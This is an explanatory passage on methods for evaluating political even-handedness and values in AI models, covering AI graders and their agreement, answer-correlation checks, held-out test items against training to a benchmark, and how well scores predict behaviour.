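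Anthropic's tests on election integrity suggest that single questions can overstate how safely a model behaves. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67% of harmful single requests safely but behaved appropriately in only 90% (±5 points) of longer conversations. The conversations were deliberately adversarial and covered different requests, so their length may not explain the whole gap.

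### When another model does the grading

People can't read millions of free-text answers, so researchers usually have an AI model grade them. The grader's leanings can affect the score. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the responses they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

The graders' 92% agreement overstates their reliability, because most responses pass. If each grader passed 90% of pairs at random, which is close to the six models' average score, they would agree 82% of the time. Under that assumption, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.56. Agreement also doesn't show that the graders are right, since models tend to make the same mistakes.

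The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one only noted that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked. Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but apparently applied different definitions of even-handedness, so the choice of grader, like the choice of questions, can change a model's score.

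Adding more questions doesn't help with this. In the model of error from *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the part that comes from a grader being unusually kind or harsh to one particular system is

σ_sj² / n_j

where n_j is the number of graders. If σ_sj is 0.2, one grader leaves a standard error of at least 0.2 however many items it grades, and four independent graders reduce that to 0.1. If all the graders favour the same side, adding more of them leaves that shared bias in place. For this reason, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, pairs Claude as a judge with a model whose political leanings are different.

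Human checks are the best protection, though they are slow. Lim and Röttger had people label 500 responses, tested six AI models against those labels, and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. It scored 0.81 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the six labels equally. It did about equally well in English and Chinese. A grader that was weaker in one language could have produced a false difference between them.

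### Checking whether the answers fit together

A model can match a group of people on average without having a similar pattern of views. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society also tend to hold traditional views about mothers and work. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* tests whether a model's answers show the same links. The study asked four small models 143 World Values Survey questions many times, treated each run as one respondent, and calculated the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions. It then measured how far these correlations were from those among people in a given country.

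When Mistral explained its reasoning before answering, its average answers were about as close to the American averages as another Western country's would be. But its table of correlations between answers was 1.62 away from the American one, while the distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Its answers were also much more strongly correlated with each other than people's were, as if they followed a simplified pattern of which opinions go together. A study that compared only the averages would have found Mistral to be the best match of the four.

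The method requires the researcher to do dozens of runs and keep all the questions in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. It also assumes that a model's runs are comparable to different people. Someone who thinks of a model as a single respondent wouldn't expect its runs to differ the way Americans do.

Consistent answers don't prove a genuine disposition either. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* suggests models may give matching answers to items about the same value only because they recognise the questionnaire's wording.

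### Keeping some items out of training

Once a test is public, a developer can train a model to pass it. The simplest protection is to split the items at random, publish one half and keep the other private. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer has probably trained it on those items. This comparison requires many items. Even with 200 in each half, a score of 95% on the public items and 90% on the private ones would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

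New test items don't help much if they closely resemble the old ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) wrote 3,240 new pairs of prompts using the categories and task types of Anthropic's public test, trained a model on them and evaluated it with Anthropic's method. The paper did this openly to study a training technique, but a developer could do the same to raise a score. The model would have practised every category in the test without seeing any of its items.

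A stronger check also changes the test format. Phan and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts to treat both sides consistently. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader in training and GPT-5.5 in the final evaluation, so that the model couldn't score well just by matching one grader's judgments. Its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for consistent framing, and from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, which uses quite different templates.

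The effect also appeared in forced choices between outcomes for different groups. Before training, the model's choices implied that it valued some groups' lives much more than others'. Afterwards, the implied values were closer to equal in all four categories, which included race and religion. This is good evidence that the training changed more than the model's answers to one test. But both political tests concentrate on American disputes, so they don't measure how the model would treat the two sides of an argument in India or Brazil.

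Outsiders can't check whether private items were selected fairly, which matters especially for tests of values. A test-maker can reduce this problem by publishing the sampling frame and procedure in advance, keeping only the draw secret, and releasing the items once they are retired. A few would have to stay in use as anchor items.

### Comparing scores with behaviour

A score meant to describe a general disposition should predict what the model does outside the test. The results so far are mostly discouraging. Didenko and colleagues cite the STONIC study, which compared models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with how they completed descriptions of situations in free text. The median correlation across 14 models was 0.04. Didenko and colleagues also cite correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task.

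Some of these correlations may be low because the measurements are noisy. If two measures have reliabilities R_1 and R_2, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_1 R_2)

When two measures have reliabilities of 0.365 and 0.8, even a perfect relationship between them would appear as a correlation of 0.54. Small samples also make real relationships harder to detect. With 26 models, as in Sakhawat and colleagues' study of news labelling, a correlation must be at least about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If one study finds no link, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists, though noise alone is unlikely to explain a result as low as STONIC's.

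The measure of behaviour may also be at fault, so researchers need to show that it can detect values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports no pattern of values in the probabilities that models assign to responses to everyday questions. To check the measure, the researchers replaced those probabilities with people's ratings of how similar each response was to their own thinking, and the expected pattern appeared. The responses could therefore reveal values, which makes the lack of a pattern in models more convincing.

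The choice of situations used to measure a model's behaviour biases the results, just as the choice of questions does. OpenAI largely avoided this bias by grading real ChatGPT conversations. Outside researchers can't repeat that check because only OpenAI has the conversations.
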